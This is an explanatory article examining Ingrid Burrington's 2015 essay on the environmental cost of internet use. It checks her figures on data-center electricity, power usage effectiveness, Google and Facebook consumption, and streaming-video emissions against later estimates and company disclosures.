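# Ingrid Burrington on the energy and environmental cost of everyday internet use

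## Burrington's 2015 essay and the argument it makes

Ingrid Burrington is a writer, artist and geographer, trained as a printmaker, whose subject is the physical equipment behind the internet, including cables, power supplies, mines and data centers (buildings full of servers that store data and run online services). The research institute Data & Society (2014) chose her for its first class of fellows, and she was its artist in residence when The Atlantic ran her series of essays on internet infrastructure between November 2015 and January 2016. *Networks of New York*, her illustrated guide to spotting network hardware on the streets of Manhattan, began as a website and a self-published book before Melville House published an expanded edition in 2016. According to her CV, she completed a doctorate in geography at the University of Delaware in 2026, with a dissertation on the history of spatial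 software. She told Todd Whitney in *Looking In from the Outside* (2026) that she still bristles at calling herself a "real" journalist, though the role was very useful for getting inside a Facebook data center.

The Atlantic series grew out of a drive from Los Angeles to New York in search of the internet. Data & Society's list of Burrington's work includes installments on submarine cables, Iowa's railroads, Facebook's data center in Altoona, Iowa, and Amazon's in northern Virginia. The installment on energy, *The Environmental Toll of a Netflix Binge*, which Nextgov republished, came out in December 2015. Despite the title, only two sentences discuss streaming, and the word "Netflix" appears once in the text, in an aside about shaming viewers. Nearly everything else concerns data centers and the utilities that supply them. The culture site The Mary Sue nonetheless covered the essay under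 the headline *How Our Incessant Netflix Watching Impacts the Environment*.

### How streaming a video uses electricity

Streaming uses electricity in three places. The viewer's device decodes the video and lights the screen. The network carries the data through a home router or cell tower, then through the internet provider's switches and long-distance cables. Servers in a data center find the requested file and send it in small packets. The viewer's electricity bill covers only the device and the home router. Burrington makes the same contrast in her essay, writing that charging a phone or laptop takes a negligible amount of power, while the video on its screen relies on data centers across the globe.

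Servers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, and they stand close together. Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Uptime Institute Global Data Center Survey 2026*, found that a typical rack, or cabinet of servers, now draws a little over 11 kilowatts on average. That is about as much heat as seven household space heaters would produce inside a wardrobe. Fans are enough for most devices, but data centers may need more elaborate systems, such as the liquid cooling mentioned in *Measuring IT Carbon Footprint* (2023). Where the climate allows, operators blow in outdoor air; Facebook (2014) announced that it would cool Altoona with outdoor air alone. Others evaporate water, which saves electricity but draws on the local water supply.

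Power and energy are easy to confuse. Power, measured in watts, is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and multiplying it by time gives energy, measured in watt-hours. A data center that draws a steady 12 megawatts (MW) uses 12 megawatt-hours every hour and about 105,000 megawatt-hours a year, or roughly 0.1 terawatt-hours.

The carbon emissions from that energy depend on its source. On a coal-heavy grid that emits 0.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the 12 MW site would account for about 95,000 tonnes a year. The same energy use would account for about 5,000 tonnes on a grid that emits 0.05 kilograms. The operator cannot choose to draw only the clean electricity from a grid. "You can't color some electrons green and some electrons black," Adam Wright of the Iowa utility MidAmerican said in WGBH's *Searching the planet to find power for the cloud* (2014). A company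 that wants cleaner power has to change what feeds the grid or move to a cleaner one.

### What power usage effectiveness measures

Data-center operators have a favorite number for efficiency, and Burrington starts her argument from it. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is a site's total energy use divided by the energy its computing equipment uses:

PUE = total facility energy ÷ computing energy

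At 1.0, the lowest possible value, every kilowatt-hour would reach the computers. Electricity that doesn't reach them is overhead, which *RESDN* (2019) lists as cooling, backup power supplies, switchgear and lighting. *The Fallacy of Sustainable Generative AI* (2026) points out that operators have to measure the value over a period such as 12 months because the need for cooling changes with the weather.

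Suppose a site runs 10 MW of computing with 2 MW of overhead. Its PUE is 12 ÷ 10, or 1.2. The owner then installs servers that do the same work on half the electricity, and the overhead stays at 2 MW. PUE is now 7 ÷ 5, or 1.4, a worse score, even though total use has fallen from 12 MW to 7. In practice the overhead would probably shrink a little too, since servers that give off less heat need less cooling. But even if the overhead also halved, PUE would only return to 1.2, which wouldn't show that the site had halved its electricity use. Waste can also improve the score. If the owner had instead kept the original servers and added 10 MW of servers that did nothing useful, and overhead had risen to 3 MW, PUE would have improved to 1.15 while the site drew 23 MW.

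The first of these problems occurs in real buildings. The fans inside a server count as computing equipment. When direct liquid cooling makes them unnecessary, the site wastes less energy but its PUE gets worse, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Is PUE too long in the tooth?*. ES Magazine's *The evolution of metrics* notes that more efficient software can have the same effect.

Burrington asked Nathan Ensmenger about PUE. Ensmenger, an informatics professor at Indiana University, was writing an environmental history of computing. In the essay he calls PUE an "atrocious metric" and says that "if you turn the lights off, you're operating at a hundred percent efficiency." This is fair as a joke, because a site gets a perfect score of 1.0 when all its electricity goes to computers, no matter what they are doing or what fuel is burned to run them. It is wrong if taken literally, because a data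 center with its lights off still has to run its cooling and backup power. If lighting accounted for 0.05 MW of the overhead in the example, switching it off would lower PUE from 1.2 to 1.195.

The complaint was already familiar in the industry. GreenMonk's *Power Usage Efficiency (PUE) is a poor data center metric* (2011) gave the example of a 2 MW facility with 1 MW of computing. If the owner cuts the computing load by 0.25 MW and overhead stays constant, PUE rises from 2.0 to 2.33, even though the facility uses less power. *xPUE* (2025) notes that PUE only tracks energy as far as the computers' power outlets, so it doesn't measure how well anyone uses the computers. *A Unified Metric Architecture for AI Infrastructure* (2025) cites earlier work that adds embodied energy, the energy used to make the equipment. PUE also leaves out water, and *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure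 energy efficiency* finds that using more water on site can often lower PUE. The Green Grid, the industry consortium behind PUE, later added separate measures for carbon and water. Its carbon measure multiplies PUE by the carbon intensity of the electricity. The example site would have a PUE of 1.2 on both grids, but its carbon measure would be 1.08 kilograms per kilowatt-hour of computing on the coal-heavy grid and 0.06 on the cleaner one.

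"Atrocious" still seems too strong a word for PUE. Nearly every operator already has the data to calculate it, and for one building doing much the same work from year to year, a falling figure means less waste. Donnellan and colleagues recommend it for that purpose, or for following trends across large samples, and advise against using it to compare a few dissimilar sites. Their survey average fell from 2.50 in 2007 to 1.65 in 2014, meaning that overhead dropped from 1.5 kilowatt-hours for each kilowatt-hour of computing to 0.65, largely through cheap fixes such as warmer supply air and barriers between hot and cold aisles. *Measuring IT Carbon Footprint* credits the metric with some of the competition that drove efficiency up.

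Since then the average has fallen slowly, to 1.52 in 2026. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.36 when larger facilities are given more weight. So when Burrington was writing, the industry had already made most of the easy savings that PUE can show. The remaining savings were mainly in the computers themselves and in the source of their power, which PUE doesn't measure.

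### From efficiency figures to the "cloud" as a factory

The essay opens with trucks carrying wind-turbine blades through the Midwest, a sight Burrington likes because it reminds her how much goes into an energy system. It then turns to data-center managers, who love to talk to journalists about efficiency. She objects that PUE describes only the inside of the building, not the total electricity used or where it comes from. A company can double its computing, and with it its electricity use, while publishing the same PUE. Burrington tries to supply the missing totals herself by comparing Google and Facebook with whole countries. On the source of the power, Gary Cook of Greenpeace told her that Facebook at first responded to questions about coal by asking people to look at its efficiency instead.

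Tate Cantrell, chief technology officer of the data-center company Verne Global, told Burrington that people imagine data centers as cathedrals of servers with white walls, when "the reality is, these are factories." His company had set up in Iceland because of the aluminum smelters there. Smelting takes enormous amounts of electricity, so the smelters' presence meant a reliable grid with predictable prices, which data centers also need. Cantrell was selling space in Iceland, so it suited him to emphasize the price of power, but the comparison with factories doesn't depend on his word. Companies choosing a data-center site weigh much the same things a manufacturer would have weighed a century ago. *Dirty Bits*, a draft of Ensmenger's research (2016), lists transport links, water, the power grid, the labor market and friendly local politics.

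Ensmenger later took the factory comparison further in *The Cloud Is a Factory*, which compares Amazon with Sears, Roebuck, a mail-order company that also depended on warehouses and railroads. He argues that the word "cloud" has helped the computer industry present itself as separate from industrial history, and so escape the environmental and social controls that governments built up for other industries. Burrington's 2015 essay uses the comparison more narrowly, to explain why electricity matters so much to these companies and why a good efficiency score leaves out most of their environmental effects. It does not make Ensmenger's argument about regulation.

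Those effects include water use, the mining of rare earths, toxic materials in hardware production, and exhaust from backup generators. As an example of the last, Burrington cites a 2012 incident in Quincy, Washington, where she writes that Microsoft ran its generators "at full tilt". Ensmenger's draft describes two episodes at Quincy. Microsoft ran diesel generators near an elementary school almost continuously, and in a related dispute with the local government it deliberately wasted electricity until a fine was reduced. Burrington may have combined the two. Sources also differ on the number of Superfund sites, places on the US government's list for toxic cleanup, in Silicon Valley. Burrington and Ensmenger both give 23, but Ensmenger's own project page at Indiana University, *What are Dirty Bits?* (2015), gives 29. Neither discrepancy affects the point that hardware manufacturing left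 contaminated ground behind.

### Distance, ignorance and the case for teaching

Burrington suggests that little of this has stirred the public partly because the impact of computing typically happens "at a remove from everyday life." In his draft, Ensmenger contrasts this with his childhood in a Pennsylvania steel town, where residents could hear and smell the mill, wiped its dust off their cars, and knew people who had been injured there. They put up with it because the mill also gave them jobs and schools. Someone streaming a film doesn't see the costs this way, because they fall in Quincy or at a mine.

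Burrington returned to this in Increment's *A rare and toxic age* (2018), which traces the materials in electronics to places such as Bayan Obo in Inner Mongolia, where rare-earth processing has left lakes of toxic waste on former farmland. There she treats distance as both a reason people fail to notice the damage and part of how the business works, since companies profit from harm that happens "somewhere else, to someone else."

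Burrington writes in the 2015 essay that most people, including most engineers who build the platforms, lack a basic understanding that different online activities use different amounts of energy. She cites no survey, but she was well placed to form an impression. In the interview with Whitney, she recalled that a decade earlier she had to explain to people what a data center was and persuade them it was worth knowing about. The better evidence in the essay comes from Ensmenger's classroom. He started his research after teaching an information-ethics course to computing undergraduates. According to the Indiana University page, the students were at least vaguely familiar with most topics, such as privacy and cybercrime, but almost all of them found the lectures on mines, chip factories and server farms new and disturbing. In the essay, he calls this material the most popular part of some of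 his courses. Bloomington, where he teaches, has three Superfund sites from hardware production, which gave the students a local reason to care.

This evidence comes from one teacher at one university, but the students were future computing professionals who hadn't known the material and didn't find it dull. Burrington concludes that such questions "need to become part of the curricula" for the people who will build better technologies. She doesn't show that engineers who learn all this will build anything differently. A programmer can write leaner code or send less data, but usually has no say over which utility supplies the servers. Burrington acknowledges that companies have far more room to act than individuals do.

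She has at least followed her own advice. A few months before the essay, Data & Society's *Knight Prototype Fund winners* (2015) announced funding for a teaching project by Burrington and Surya Mattu, a fellow at the institute. The result, *Networks Land* (2016), uses games, field trips and hands-on objects to explain how the internet physically works, mainly to 11- to 14-year-olds. Between 2019 and 2025, Burrington taught a course on ethics in computer science three times for the engineering department at the Cooper Union in New York, where the students were much closer to the audience she wrote the essay for.

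### Planning for longer than the industry does

"The Cloud optimizes for real-time, not geologic time," Burrington writes in the last part of the essay. She thinks the technology industry rarely faces long-term questions of maintenance and scale. Yet its networks follow very old routes. Telegraph companies strung their wires beside the railroads because the ground there was already flat and clear, and Ensmenger traces the telecommunications company Sprint to the Southern Pacific railroad, which had laid cable along its tracks. In her companion piece on Iowa, which the Internet Hall of Fame's *How Railroad History Shaped Internet History* (2016) highlighted, Burrington finds data centers clustering in the state where the first transcontinental railroad began.

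A line's route can therefore last a century and a half, though operators replace the equipment connected to it every few years. One in three operators in Uptime Institute's *Data Center Capacity Growth Trends* (2026) said their organization typically replaces its servers every three years. The buildings stay in use much longer. In the survey by Donnellan and colleagues, 27 percent of respondents worked in data centers more than 15 years old, and operators keep these older, less efficient sites running because they need the capacity. In the same survey, 76 percent said their management was at least somewhat concerned about forecasting its future capacity needs, up from 68 percent in 2024.

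All of this fits Burrington's complaint about short planning horizons, but it doesn't establish her warning that the existing infrastructure "can't last much longer" under growing demand. She names no component that is about to fail and gives no date. Age alone doesn't show that the infrastructure is near its limit, since an old route can carry new cable. She also doesn't say how many years ahead anyone should plan, or who should do it.

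## Checking the essay's numbers for Google, Facebook and streamed video

Burrington's warning about growing demand depends on how much electricity the internet uses, and she gives three figures for it. Her comparison for Google is about a hundred times too high, while the one for Facebook is about right. Her figure for streaming comes from a coal-industry report whose arithmetic is wrong.

### Google, Facebook and the countries they resemble

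Burrington writes that Google put its data centers at 0.01 percent of global electricity use. To convert that to kilowatt-hours, she started from the US Energy Information Administration's figure for world consumption in 2012, 19,710 billion kilowatt-hours. Google's share would be 1.97 billion kilowatt-hours, or about 2 terawatt-hours (TWh).

Google's own disclosure of September 2011 leads to nearly the same answer. The company was drawing 260 million watts around the clock, according to MIT Technology Review's *What It Takes to Power Google* (2011). Over a year, that comes to:

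260 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 2.28 million megawatt-hours ≈ 2.3 TWh

Newser's *Google Electricity Use* (2011) gives Google's total electricity use for 2010 as 2.26 TWh. Jonathan Koomey, a Stanford researcher who studies computing's electricity use, told MIT Technology Review that data centers accounted for 80 to 90 percent of Google's power. That would be 1.8 to 2.0 TWh, which fits the 0.01 percent figure well.

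In the essay, though, Burrington equates Google's electricity use with Turkey's. Turkey consumed 207 TWh in 2014, according to Austria-Forum's *Turkey*, which reproduces figures from Burrington's source, the CIA World Factbook. A statistics page also titled *Turkey* gives 2,769 kilowatt-hours per person for 2012, or roughly 208 TWh for about 75 million people. Burrington probably read 0.01 percent as 0.01, which is 1 percent. One percent of world consumption is 197 TWh, close to Turkey's total.

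Burrington could tell the number was off. She calls it "impossibly high" in the same paragraph where she cites the 260 million watts and compares them to Salt Lake City's consumption. Multiplying those watts by the hours in a year would have exposed the mistake, as would checking the number against the whole industry's use. In *My new study of data center electricity use in 2010*, Koomey (2011) estimated that all data centers together used between 1.1 and 1.5 percent of the world's electricity. If Google alone had used 1 percent, very little would have been left for everyone else. Nextgov's copy of the essay still has the Turkey comparison and carries no correction.

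The Facebook comparison holds. Facebook reported that its data centers used 986 million kilowatt-hours (just under 1 TWh), which Burrington writes is around the amount Burkina Faso used in 2012. Austria-Forum's *Burkina Faso* puts the country's electricity use at 1.2 TWh in 2014, and it was probably somewhat lower two years earlier.

Together, however, the two comparisons imply that Google used about 200 times as much electricity as Facebook, when the real ratio was about two. Burkina Faso is also an odd choice for comparison, since Facebook's data centers matched a whole country's use mainly because that country had so little electricity. Some 17 million people shared that 1.2 TWh, which is about 70 kilowatt-hours each, or a fortieth of what the average person in Turkey used. Those data centers accounted for 0.005 percent of world electricity.

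### The phone and the refrigerator

For streaming, Burrington cites a study estimating that a smartphone playing an hour of video a week uses more power in a year than a new refrigerator. She doesn't name the study, but says the "American Coal Association" sponsored it. It is almost certainly *The Cloud Begins with Coal* by Mark Mills (2013). The National Mining Association and the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity sponsored Mills, who ran a consultancy called Digital Power Group. He made a bolder claim than Burrington reports, writing that an hour of video a week on a tablet or smartphone "consumes annually more electricity in the remote networks than two new refrigerators use".

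His first endnote contains the calculation. He assumed high-definition video at 2.8 gigabytes (GB) an hour over a wireless network that uses 2 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte:

2.8 GB × 52 hours × 2 kWh per GB ≈ 291 kWh a year

Mills rounded this to 300 kilowatt-hours, then added another 300 for manufacturing the network equipment and 100 for manufacturing the tablet. The total is 700, the same as two efficient refrigerators at 350 each. Even on these assumptions his sentence is wrong, because the networks account for only 600 of the 700. The note also leaves out data centers, which is a problem for Burrington because she cites the claim right after explaining that a phone's video depends on data centers across the globe.

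Koomey replied the same month in *Does Your iPhone Use As Much Electricity As A Fridge?* (2013). He objected that 2.8 GB an hour was the peak rate for the best picture quality, which hardly anyone would choose on a phone. Mills's assumptions implied 12 GB a month, while a survey of smartphone users found about 1 GB. Mills had credited his figure of 2 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte to a University of Melbourne study, so Koomey wrote to its principal author, Kerry Hinton, who couldn't see how anyone had got that number from it. Hinton calculated 0.4 to 0.8 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte for the 4G networks it covered. Koomey used 12 GB a year at 0.6 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, added allowances for manufacturing the network and the phone, and arrived at 61 kilowatt-hours. He also found that the average new American refrigerator used 574 kilowatt-hours, not 350.

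Others redid the calculation in the following weeks. The Breakthrough Institute, a Californian research organization, had promoted a one-refrigerator version in *Bracing for the Cloud* that used a much higher figure for energy per gigabyte. Koomey thought that figure came from older 2G and 3G networks and shouldn't be combined with the data use of 4G phones. David Douglas, a senior fellow at the institute and former chief sustainability officer of Sun Microsystems, then corrected both calculations in the institute's *The Cloud Needs More Precise Energy Accounting*. Mills answered his critics in the institute's *The Bottom Line on iPhones vs. Refrigerators*.

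| Calculation | Data per year | Network electricity per GB | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mills, original report | 146 GB | 2 kWh | 700 kWh |
| Breakthrough Institute, average iPhone | 19 GB | 19 kWh | 388 kWh |
| Mills's reply, Breakthrough Institute | 145 GB | 2 kWh | 415 kWh |
| Douglas's correction of Mills, Breakthrough Institute | 19 GB | 2 kWh | 178 kWh |
| Koomey | 12 GB | 0.6 kWh | 61 kWh |

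The totals don't all cover the same things. In his reply, for instance, Mills leaves out the manufacture of network equipment and adds 15 kilowatt-hours for data centers. Koomey's figure of 61 is for an average phone user, while Mills's is for someone who watches an hour of high-definition video every week. But the refrigerator claim is wrong even for that viewer. At 0.6 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, 146 gigabytes takes 87 kilowatt-hours. Adding Koomey's allowances for manufacturing brings the total to about 180, roughly half of what Mills's efficient refrigerator uses.

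Mills defended the heavy data use by arguing that average users would come to use as much data as heavy users did then, and he expected data use to grow far faster than efficiency. People now watch more video on their phones. However, by 2019 researchers estimated that 4G networks used 0.1 to 0.2 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, so Mills's 145 GB would have taken between 15 and 29 kilowatt-hours instead of 300.

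He had made a similar claim in 2000, when he and Peter Huber wrote that the network behind a wireless Palm VII organizer used more electricity than a refrigerator. Koomey and his colleagues found that estimate too high by a factor of 2,000. Koomey's *Story on NPR's Marketplace about the fridge vs. iPhone comparison* quotes Bruce Nordman of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, who said such claims spread because nobody cares about a one-headed cat around the corner, but everyone wants to see one with three heads.

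Burrington told her readers that coal interests had paid for the study, and she called this weird. The Mary Sue reprinted the passage, including the sponsorship, and responded with "Ouch." Readers had reason to be suspicious of the study because of its sponsor, but they couldn't tell from the sponsorship that Koomey had rebutted the calculation more than two years before the essay came out.

### The half-hour show and the four-mile drive

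A similar dispute began in 2019, when Maxime Efoui-Hess of the Shift Project, a French think tank, told the news agency AFP that watching a half-hour show would emit 1.6 kilograms of carbon dioxide, as much as driving 3.9 miles. Donovan (2019) reported this in *Chill your Netflix habit, climate experts say*, and news outlets around the world repeated it, usually as a figure for Netflix. Koomey (2020), in *Go ahead and watch a movie on Netflix!*, estimated that the same half hour emits under 20 grams and probably much less, which makes Efoui-Hess's figure at least 80 times as high.

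George Kamiya, an analyst at the International Energy Agency (IEA), identified a large part of the cause of the overestimate in the IEA's *The carbon footprint of streaming video* (2020). The Shift Project had meant to assume that video streams at 3 megabits per second but had apparently calculated with 3 megabytes per second. A byte is eight bits, so its figure for an hour of video was 10.8 GB instead of 1.35 GB.

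In the think tank's reply, *Did The Shift Project really overestimate the carbon footprint of online video?*, Efoui Hess and Geist (2020) confirm the mistake. They explain that the figure was an on-the-spot answer to a journalist's question about 30 minutes of video, based on a spreadsheet containing the error. They correct it to 0.4 kilograms an hour, or 0.2 per half hour. They add that the figure was an average for all online video and that the error didn't affect their published reports, which use a different method.

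Efoui Hess and Geist attribute about 90 percent of the gap with Kamiya to this one confusion of bits and bytes. That is right if the gap is measured in grams, but it understates the remaining disagreement. In December 2020 Kamiya lowered his estimate from 82 grams an hour to 36. The original claim of 3.2 kilograms an hour is about 90 times that. Correcting the error divides the claim by 8, which still leaves it about 11 times Kamiya's estimate.

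Kamiya attributes the rest to the Shift Project's assumptions. He estimates that it overestimated the energy intensity of data centers about 35-fold and of networks about 50-fold. It underestimated the energy use of viewing devices about fourfold because it assumed that people watch only on phones and laptops, whereas Netflix says 70 percent of its viewing is on televisions. Kamiya estimates that an hour of Netflix in 2019 used 0.077 kilowatt-hours, with the device accounting for 72 percent, the network for 23 percent and data centers for 5 percent.

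Burrington's essay treats the device's electricity use as negligible and attributes most of the consumption to the data center. When someone streams video to a television, the device uses most of the electricity and the data center's share is negligible. She is closer to the truth about phones, because transmission accounts for more than 80 percent of the electricity used in streaming to one, but the network uses that electricity, not data centers.

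Kamiya's comparison with Netflix's reported electricity use is a weaker argument than it looks. He notes that the corrected Shift Project figure implies that Netflix streaming uses 94 TWh a year, 200 times the 0.45 TWh that Netflix reported. But Netflix's number excludes viewers' televisions and their internet providers' networks. For the same viewing hours, Kamiya's own estimate of 0.077 kilowatt-hours per hour gives about 9.4 TWh, which is still about 20 times what Netflix reported.

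Scaling up an estimate is a better check when the two totals being compared cover the same equipment. A claim on British television about the song "Despacito" implied that an hour of YouTube uses 1.66 kilowatt-hours. Kamiya calculates that at that rate YouTube would use over 600 terawatt-hours a year, more than all the world's data centers and data transmission networks combined.

### Why estimates for an hour of video differ

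Estimates depend heavily on what they include. The Carbon Trust, a London-based advisory organization, put Europe's 2020 figure at 55 grams per hour, according to Digital TV News' *Carbon Trust releases white paper on CO2 impact of streaming* (2021). That figure includes the electricity a television uses but not the emissions from making it. The consultancy Carnstone found that manufacturing and other stages outside use cause 80 percent of a television's emissions. Including them would therefore make the television's contribution to the footprint five times as large.

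In *(Non)Knowing the Environmental Impact of Video Streaming*, Keilbach (2025) points out that Netflix helped fund the Carbon Trust study, which found a small footprint for streaming, and that broadcasters sponsored the Carnstone study, which found that ordinary broadcast television does best. She argues that the choice of boundary can be enough to produce a result the funders welcome, though she doesn't accuse either study of miscalculating.

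Old data can cause even larger errors. According to Kamiya, the energy that networks use per gigabyte has halved about every two years since 2000, so a factor measured in 2010 would be about 32 times too high by 2020. In *Streaming Media's Environmental Impact*, Marks, Clark and colleagues (2020) used 4.91 kilowatt-hours per gigabyte, based on Swedish data up to 2010 and British data up to 2012. They acknowledged that this was a bit high. They calculated that 35 hours of video emitted 2.68 tonnes of carbon dioxide, but published a *Correction* (2021) because the carbon factor had been copied with one zero too few. The corrected result is still about 7.7 kilograms an hour, more than 200 times Kamiya's estimate.

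Laura Marks, a media scholar at Simon Fraser University, conceded in *Why did the International Energy Association attack The Shift Project?* that some of Kamiya's technical criticism was justified, but thought he had played down the problem by concentrating on Netflix. Her team's *Final report, evidence brief, and best practices* (2021) put all streaming at 1.2 to 1.4 percent of world greenhouse gas emissions. Kamiya puts all digital technology at around 1.5 percent of carbon emissions, which would leave almost nothing for other computing. Marks uses a higher total for digital technology, 2.7 to 3.3 percent, so they partly disagree about the size of the whole sector.

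Even an up-to-date figure per gigabyte can mislead, because network equipment uses nearly as much power when idle as when busy. Koomey raised this problem with his own method in 2013. Mytton, in *How much energy do data centers use?*, explains that a network device's power depends on the number and speed of its ports, not on how much data passes through them. A home router that draws a steady 10 watts uses 10 watt-hours during an hour of standard-definition video at 0.7 GB and the same during an hour of ultra-high definition at 7 GB, but a per-gigabyte calculation would attribute ten times as much energy to the second. Kamiya therefore switched to network energy per hour of viewing, which helped lower his estimate from 82 grams to 36.

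The electricity used by streaming can be given as an average or a marginal figure, and the two are very different. The average divides the whole network's electricity among its users, and suits someone who wants to know how much of it to attribute to video. The marginal figure is the extra electricity used when one more person presses play, which for the network is close to zero. It grows over several years because operators build capacity for the traffic they expect. Mills and the Shift Project, in its spreadsheet, both failed to distinguish the two figures and presented an average as though each viewer caused that much use.

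The Carbon Trust's 55 grams is the newest of these estimates, and Netflix has cited it in its annual reports since 2021. It is higher than Kamiya's 36 grams even though Europe's electricity is cleaner than the world average, so the Carbon Trust must have counted more energy per hour. Both are well below the Shift Project's corrected 400 grams. By Kamiya's estimate, an hour of Netflix emits about as much as driving 200 meters.

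### What happened to the total

Burrington's larger worry is about the total, which a small figure per hour doesn't settle. Efoui Hess and Geist also point out that all the world's streaming has a high impact even though streaming one video can have a low one. For data centers, the best evidence on the total comes from *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates* (2020), by Eric Masanet and colleagues. Earlier forecasts extrapolated from the growth in demand for data services. Masanet's team instead built a bottom-up estimate from data on how many servers and other devices were installed and how much electricity they used.

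The world's data centers used about 205 TWh in 2018, roughly 1 percent of global electricity and only 6 percent more than in 2010, according to AGCI's *March 2020 Research Review* (2020). Demand for their services rose rapidly over those years, but more efficient hardware and a shift of work from small server rooms to very large, well-run sites offset much of the growth. Burrington, writing in the middle of this period, was right that connectivity was expanding quickly, but data centers' electricity use barely grew with it.

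Koomey's consulting firm took part in the study, so it isn't fully independent of his earlier rebuttals, but the study has stood up well. Mytton (2025), in *Data center energy and AI in 2025*, describes a review he co-wrote of 258 estimates from 46 publications, which found only two groups' global models credible, Masanet's and the Borderstep Institute's in Germany. Borderstep's numbers are higher, as Efoui Hess and Geist note, so even the credible models disagree about the level. The 205 TWh also excludes transmission networks, which Kamiya puts at around 250 TWh, and viewers' devices. Electricity use can also grow fast at individual companies while the total stays flat. Netflix's rose 84 percent in 2019 while its subscriptions rose 20 percent.

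Masanet explains in UC Santa Barbara's *The World's Data Plan* that his team released its model and data because he wanted better monitoring.

### What companies disclose

Keilbach argues that company reports have made the footprint of streaming harder to know, even as they have grown longer. Netflix's first environmental report, for 2019, was eight pages. It put energy use at 94,000 megawatt-hours for the company's offices, studios and delivery network, and another 357,000 for its partners' data centers. The report for 2023 runs to eighty pages and gives three different emissions totals for each year, calculated under three sets of accounting rules. In 2022 Netflix had added together figures from different methods in one table and revised those for earlier years. Amazon and Disney don't report on streaming separately.

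She makes a good case that an ordinary reader can't get a clear answer from these documents. But the larger uncertainties in estimates for an hour of video are in networks and televisions, which Netflix doesn't own. Data centers account for only 5 percent of Kamiya's figure, so if Netflix had reported only half of its true consumption, his total would rise by about 5 percent.

Disclosure matters much more for company-wide totals. The Tech's *Google defends its huge use of electricity* (2011) reports that Google kept its electricity use secret until September 2011, and that analysts suspected it found the number embarrassing or feared helping competitors. The figure Google then published, 260 million watts, made Burrington doubt her own comparison with Turkey.

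## Who should act: viewers, technology companies or utilities

Fuller disclosure would show how much electricity a company uses but wouldn't settle who should do something about it. Near the end of the 2015 essay, Burrington writes that "shaming consumers for their Netflix binges doesn't exactly mobilize a base" and that companies have "a lot more agency" to make choices that would reduce the damage. Even so, she finds it weird that so few people know about the energy involved. She never asks anyone to watch less, but she doesn't claim that watching has no effect.

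Arguments about streaming often fail to separate who causes the demand, who can change the supply and who should know about either. Someone who presses play adds to the demand but has no say in whether a utility burns coal to meet it. The utility decides which power plants to build, and a large technology company can bargain with it. A programmer may have no influence over the supply but still have good reason to understand how it works. Burrington says control of the supply lies with technology companies and, behind them, regional power companies. She says the American coal problem is mainly in the hands of the power companies. She wants nearly everyone to know more. In 2015 she said little about whether the demand itself is justified, but she took up that question in 2019.

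### What big customers got from their utilities

Greenpeace started campaigning about data centers in 2010, when Facebook's ran on 50 to 60 percent coal, according to Greenpeace's Gary Cook. Facebook protested that it just bought electricity off the grid like everyone else. In 2011 it became one of the first big technology companies to commit to running entirely on renewable energy, and Burrington gives Greenpeace much of the credit. Cook was describing his own organization's success, but WGBH also reported that Greenpeace had pressured Apple and Facebook. The commitment was slow to take effect. In *Bringing New Wind to Iowa*, Facebook's data center energy manager, Vincent Van Son, gave a target of 25 percent clean energy for 2015, and Fortune (2016) reported a target of 50 percent by 2018.

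Burrington's examples of pressure on utilities are weaker. She writes that Google pressured Duke Energy into creating a renewable-energy program in North Carolina, but doesn't describe the program. In Iowa, she says, MidAmerican's decision to cancel a nuclear project "conveniently coincided" with Facebook's investment in wind. The timing doesn't show that Facebook caused the cancellation. If it did, the climate gained less than the example suggests, because nuclear plants, like wind farms, emit almost no carbon while running. In Nevada, the data-center company Switch got renewable power from the state's utility only after Apple had demanded it.

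The Nevada case also shows how few companies have this kind of influence. Burrington points out that Facebook and Google are a minor part of an industry that includes hospitals, banks, universities, government agencies and firms that rent out server space. Most of these can't underwrite a wind farm. Cook thought the largest technology companies had influence because they were among utilities' biggest sources of new demand. A company's power to insist on clean electricity therefore comes partly from its plans to use more electricity, which is a problem for anyone relying on that power to reduce environmental damage.

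Companies can also use their influence over utilities to save money. In December 2011 Microsoft faced a $210,000 penalty from the utility in Grant County, Washington, because it had used much less electricity than it had forecast. Yahoo paid a similar penalty of $94,608. Microsoft wrote that it could instead waste about $70,000 worth of electricity and come out $140,000 ahead, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *The high costs of Internet convenience* (2012), a reprint of a New York Times investigation. Its demand rose from 28.5 to 34 MW in three days, and the utility's board voted 4 to 1 to waive all but $60,000 of the penalty. Christian Belady, Microsoft's general manager for data centers, told Data Center Knowledge that the company had reacted without considering the wider implications and had quickly reversed course.

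Burrington attributes technology companies' wind deals to financial interest rather than altruism. Wind prices are more stable than coal prices, so a long contract for wind makes budgeting easier. If the companies were motivated by altruism, she writes, they would spend their billions on turbines for whole cities.

### How Facebook's wind deal in Iowa worked

While Facebook was settling on Altoona as the site for its fourth data center, it began working with a local developer, RPM Access, on a wind project near Wellsburg, about 60 miles away. Facebook then transferred its rights to MidAmerican, which would build, own and operate the turbines. Van Son gave the capacity as up to 138 MW, which Facebook later rounded to 140.

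Capacity is what the turbines produce in a good wind, so the yearly output is much lower than 138 MW around the clock. Amazon's wind farm in Texas gives an idea of how much lower. It has a capacity of 253 MW and, according to Amazon, adds more than a million megawatt-hours a year to the grid, about 45 percent of the theoretical maximum. If Wellsburg did as well, it would produce:

138 MW × 8,760 hours × 0.45 ≈ 544,000 MWh a year

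Each megawatt-hour of renewable electricity comes with one renewable energy certificate, a tradable record of its source. Suppose the data center draws a steady 50 MW, or 438,000 megawatt-hours a year. Facebook can match all of that with certificates from Wellsburg and have some left over. On a windy night the turbines produce 138 MW, and 88 MW goes to other customers. On a calm night they produce nothing, and the data center draws all 50 MW from whatever other plants are running, including any that burn coal. The annual certificate total does not reflect this difference.

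Facebook worded its claim to fit this arrangement, saying Altoona would run on 100 percent renewable energy "as tracked by renewable energy certificates" and, in Van Son's post, "on an annualized basis". Adam Wright of MidAmerican confirmed to WGBH that no line runs from the turbines to the building. The data center is still running, as Meta (2026) shows in a video tour, and a yearly claim of this kind needs new certificates every year.

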